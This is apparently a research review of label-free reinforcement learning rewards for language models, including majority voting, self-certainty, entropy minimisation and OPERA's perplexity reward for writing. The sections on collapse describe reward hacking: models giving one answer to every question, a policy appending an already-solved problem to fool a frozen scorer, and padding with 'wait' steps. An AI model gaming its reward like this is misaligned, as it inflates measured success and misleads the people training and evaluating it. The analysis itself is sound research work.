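The two Qwen models are base models. Their scores rose a lot on maths but little or not at all on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on one test also improved scores on the others, so the models weren't just settling on answers to particular questions. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its original majority votes. Its most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions, which the simple theory assumes doesn't happen.

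Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to end its responses sooner. The same small model initially solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones, which suggests that the maths wasn't the main obstacle on the easiest problems. After training, its responses to those problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have kept writing until it was cut off. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

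Zuo and colleagues also examined why training works even though the most common answer is often wrong. On AIME, that answer was right for only 37% of questions at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong responses differed from the most common answer, so they correctly received a zero. The 92% is less impressive given that the model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every response a zero would have been about 87% accurate and taught it nothing.

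Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards. The last two columns are tests of writing code and predicting its output:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
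| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty produced most of the gain on maths that rewarding correct answers did, and a larger gain on code, even though the training set contained no code. The model rewarded for self-certainty tended to explain its approach before writing a program. In one published example, the model rewarded for correct answers returned the blank template from the question, so part of the difference on code may come from whether a model attempts the task at all.

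*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to lower its entropy did as well as or better than one trained with standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples. The researchers also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the logits as the model wrote. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched GPT-4o on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

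### Gains that may not come from the reward

Nearly all the large gains are in Qwen models, and some Qwen maths models improve even under random rewards. The gains under random rewards must come from something in the training other than the information in the reward, such as the strengthening of behaviours the model already had. Experiments with confidence rewards therefore need a comparison run that uses random rewards.

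The results on entropy raise the same doubt. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 when trained only to increase its entropy. Agarwal and colleagues got their gains by lowering entropy. If models from one family improve whether entropy is raised or lowered, low entropy may not be the cause of the gains.

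For comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave each response a random reward of 0 or 1, and Qwen2.5-3B became much worse. Random rewards therefore don't improve every Qwen model, and self-certainty seems to have contributed to the gains in this experiment.

Learning the expected format can also look like learning to reason. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which also used an entropy reward, notes that the Qwen maths models started at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions, so they had room for very large gains. Likewise, Zhao and colleagues' smallest model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths problems. Before training, it produced repetitive nonsense in the chat format, though it must already have been able to do most of the maths.

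Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, measured the effect of format. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write its own problems and trained it on majority votes among its answers, then repeated the training with a reward only for proper formatting. Majority votes raised accuracy on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%, and the format reward alone produced about 70% of that gain, reaching 55.3%. The votes mattered much more on three-digit multiplication, where they raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% and the format reward reached only 82.6%.

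Outside the Qwen family, the gains from self-certainty were smaller and came from models that had already received some post-training. Accuracy on MATH rose from 43.6% to 47.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 30.2% to 37.2% for a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model. The base version of the same Llama model stayed near zero. Zhao and colleagues think it couldn't handle the chat format, so the prompt may have caused this.

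The best evidence that a base model can benefit without having seen the test answers is in *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*. The researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with the test material removed, and it still improved after about ten updates on a single unlabelled example. That is too little training to teach a model much maths, so the model almost certainly had the ability already.

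### Collapse when training continues

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for much longer, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat rewards based on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They also tuned four training settings for each of five confidence rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. They note that Shafayat and colleagues (2025) had already identified reward hacking as a limitation of majority voting.

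The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest. But a model can exploit majority voting by giving the same final answer to every question, which makes all its responses agree and earns a perfect reward. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* warns of a similar shortcut, in which a model becomes confident of frequent wrong answers without reasoning carefully. The paper tries to prevent this by filtering out questions where the responses already agree too much.

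Short experiments can easily miss a collapse. Zhao and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking in their main runs with self-certainty, but those runs lasted only 58 updates. Reward hacking did appear when a frozen copy of the base model supplied the score. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen model gave that text a high self-certainty score, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Scoring each response with the current policy avoided this exploit, at least for the length of that experiment.

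To see what individual questions contribute, He and colleagues trained the same base model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for high average log-probability. On 22 of them, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

They then trained on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was usually wrong, and the model started solving two other problems. This shows that sharpening on some questions can improve answers to others, even when the training answers are wrong. However, the two test problems were the ones that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were unusually easy to fix.

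Training on very small datasets didn't cause the collapse, which makes these rewards safer for adapting a model to a narrow task than for training it at scale. He et al. also propose a use for the collapse. The number of updates before a base model collapses predicts how much the model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it can be measured without labels.

### Why prose is harder

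Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, and two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence. A program could group essays by meaning, but this would only find the most common thesis, not the best-argued essay.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of quality in writing. The opening a model produces most often is probably a cliché, and good pieces can differ from one another as much as bad ones do. Entropy and self-certainty can be computed for any text, but rewarding confidence on these measures would favour predictable prose. People's ratings of GPT-2's text fell once the text became too probable.

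Zhao and colleagues have one result on more open-ended requests, from AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training Qwen2.5-14B on maths problems with self-certainty as the reward raised its win rate from 8.5% to 20.6%. Rewarding correct maths answers instead raised it to 17.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding confidence. Neither run rewarded the model for answering open-ended requests, and it may again have improved mostly at following instructions.

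### OPERA's reward for writing

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, designed a reward for writing based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model and equals the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. They present this reward as a replacement for judgements by other language models. But they measure the perplexity of a reference response that comes with the prompt, not of the policy's own response.

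The policy first writes out its reasoning, then its response. The reward has two parts. The first counts the reasoning steps that contain a word such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference more probable. If there are n such steps, this part is tanh(n/2), which levels off just below 1. The second part is the share of the other responses to the same prompt that make the reference less probable than this one does. The full reward is

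R = 0.7 × tanh(n/2) + 0.3 × (share of other responses beaten)

A response with three useful steps that beats 12 of the 15 others would get 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.87.

The first part looks easy to exploit because any increase in the reference's probability counts, however small. A pointless "wait" might raise that probability slightly about half the time, so eight of them would typically produce four increases and a score of 0.96 out of 1.

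Other models and curated data come in at almost every stage:

- Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written. Perplexity decided which continuations to keep.
- A language model compared draft responses with the references and kept only the writing prompts on which the drafts scored 2 to 3 out of 5.
- Reinforcement learning used 1,165 writing prompts, each with a reference, and 509 maths problems with the true answers as the reward.
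- GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the writing. No people did.

The starting models weren't purely pretrained either. Qwen3-8B, for example, already reasoned at length and scored 95.6% on MATH-500.

These are the scores on four writing tests before training, after fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | With RL | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | With RL |
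|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelloBench, completing texts | 6.6 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 38.9 |
| HelloBench, writing to a brief | −26.1 | 37.5 | 49.8 | 37.1 | 42.0 | 49.8 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 37.8 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| WritingBench | 49.6 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

For Llama, fine-tuning on the larger model's reasoning produced 84% to 98% of the total gain on each test. Reinforcement learning made a clear difference only on writing to a brief, where the reported standard deviations are around 10 points. Qwen scored 77.9 on WritingBench after reinforcement learning on the maths problems alone, almost as high as the 78.2 it scored with the full method, but its creative writing score fell.

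The perplexity reward worked better than one realistic alternative, a language model's scores against a written rubric. When Jiang and colleagues used those scores instead, Qwen did worse on all four tests, by 1.4 to 6.4 points. They also compared the second part of the reward with GPT-4o's ratings of eight responses to each of 50 prompts, and found a rank correlation of 0.58. So comparing a response with a good reference can provide a reasonable reward for prose. But the reference supplies much of the standard of quality, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the reward would still work without one.
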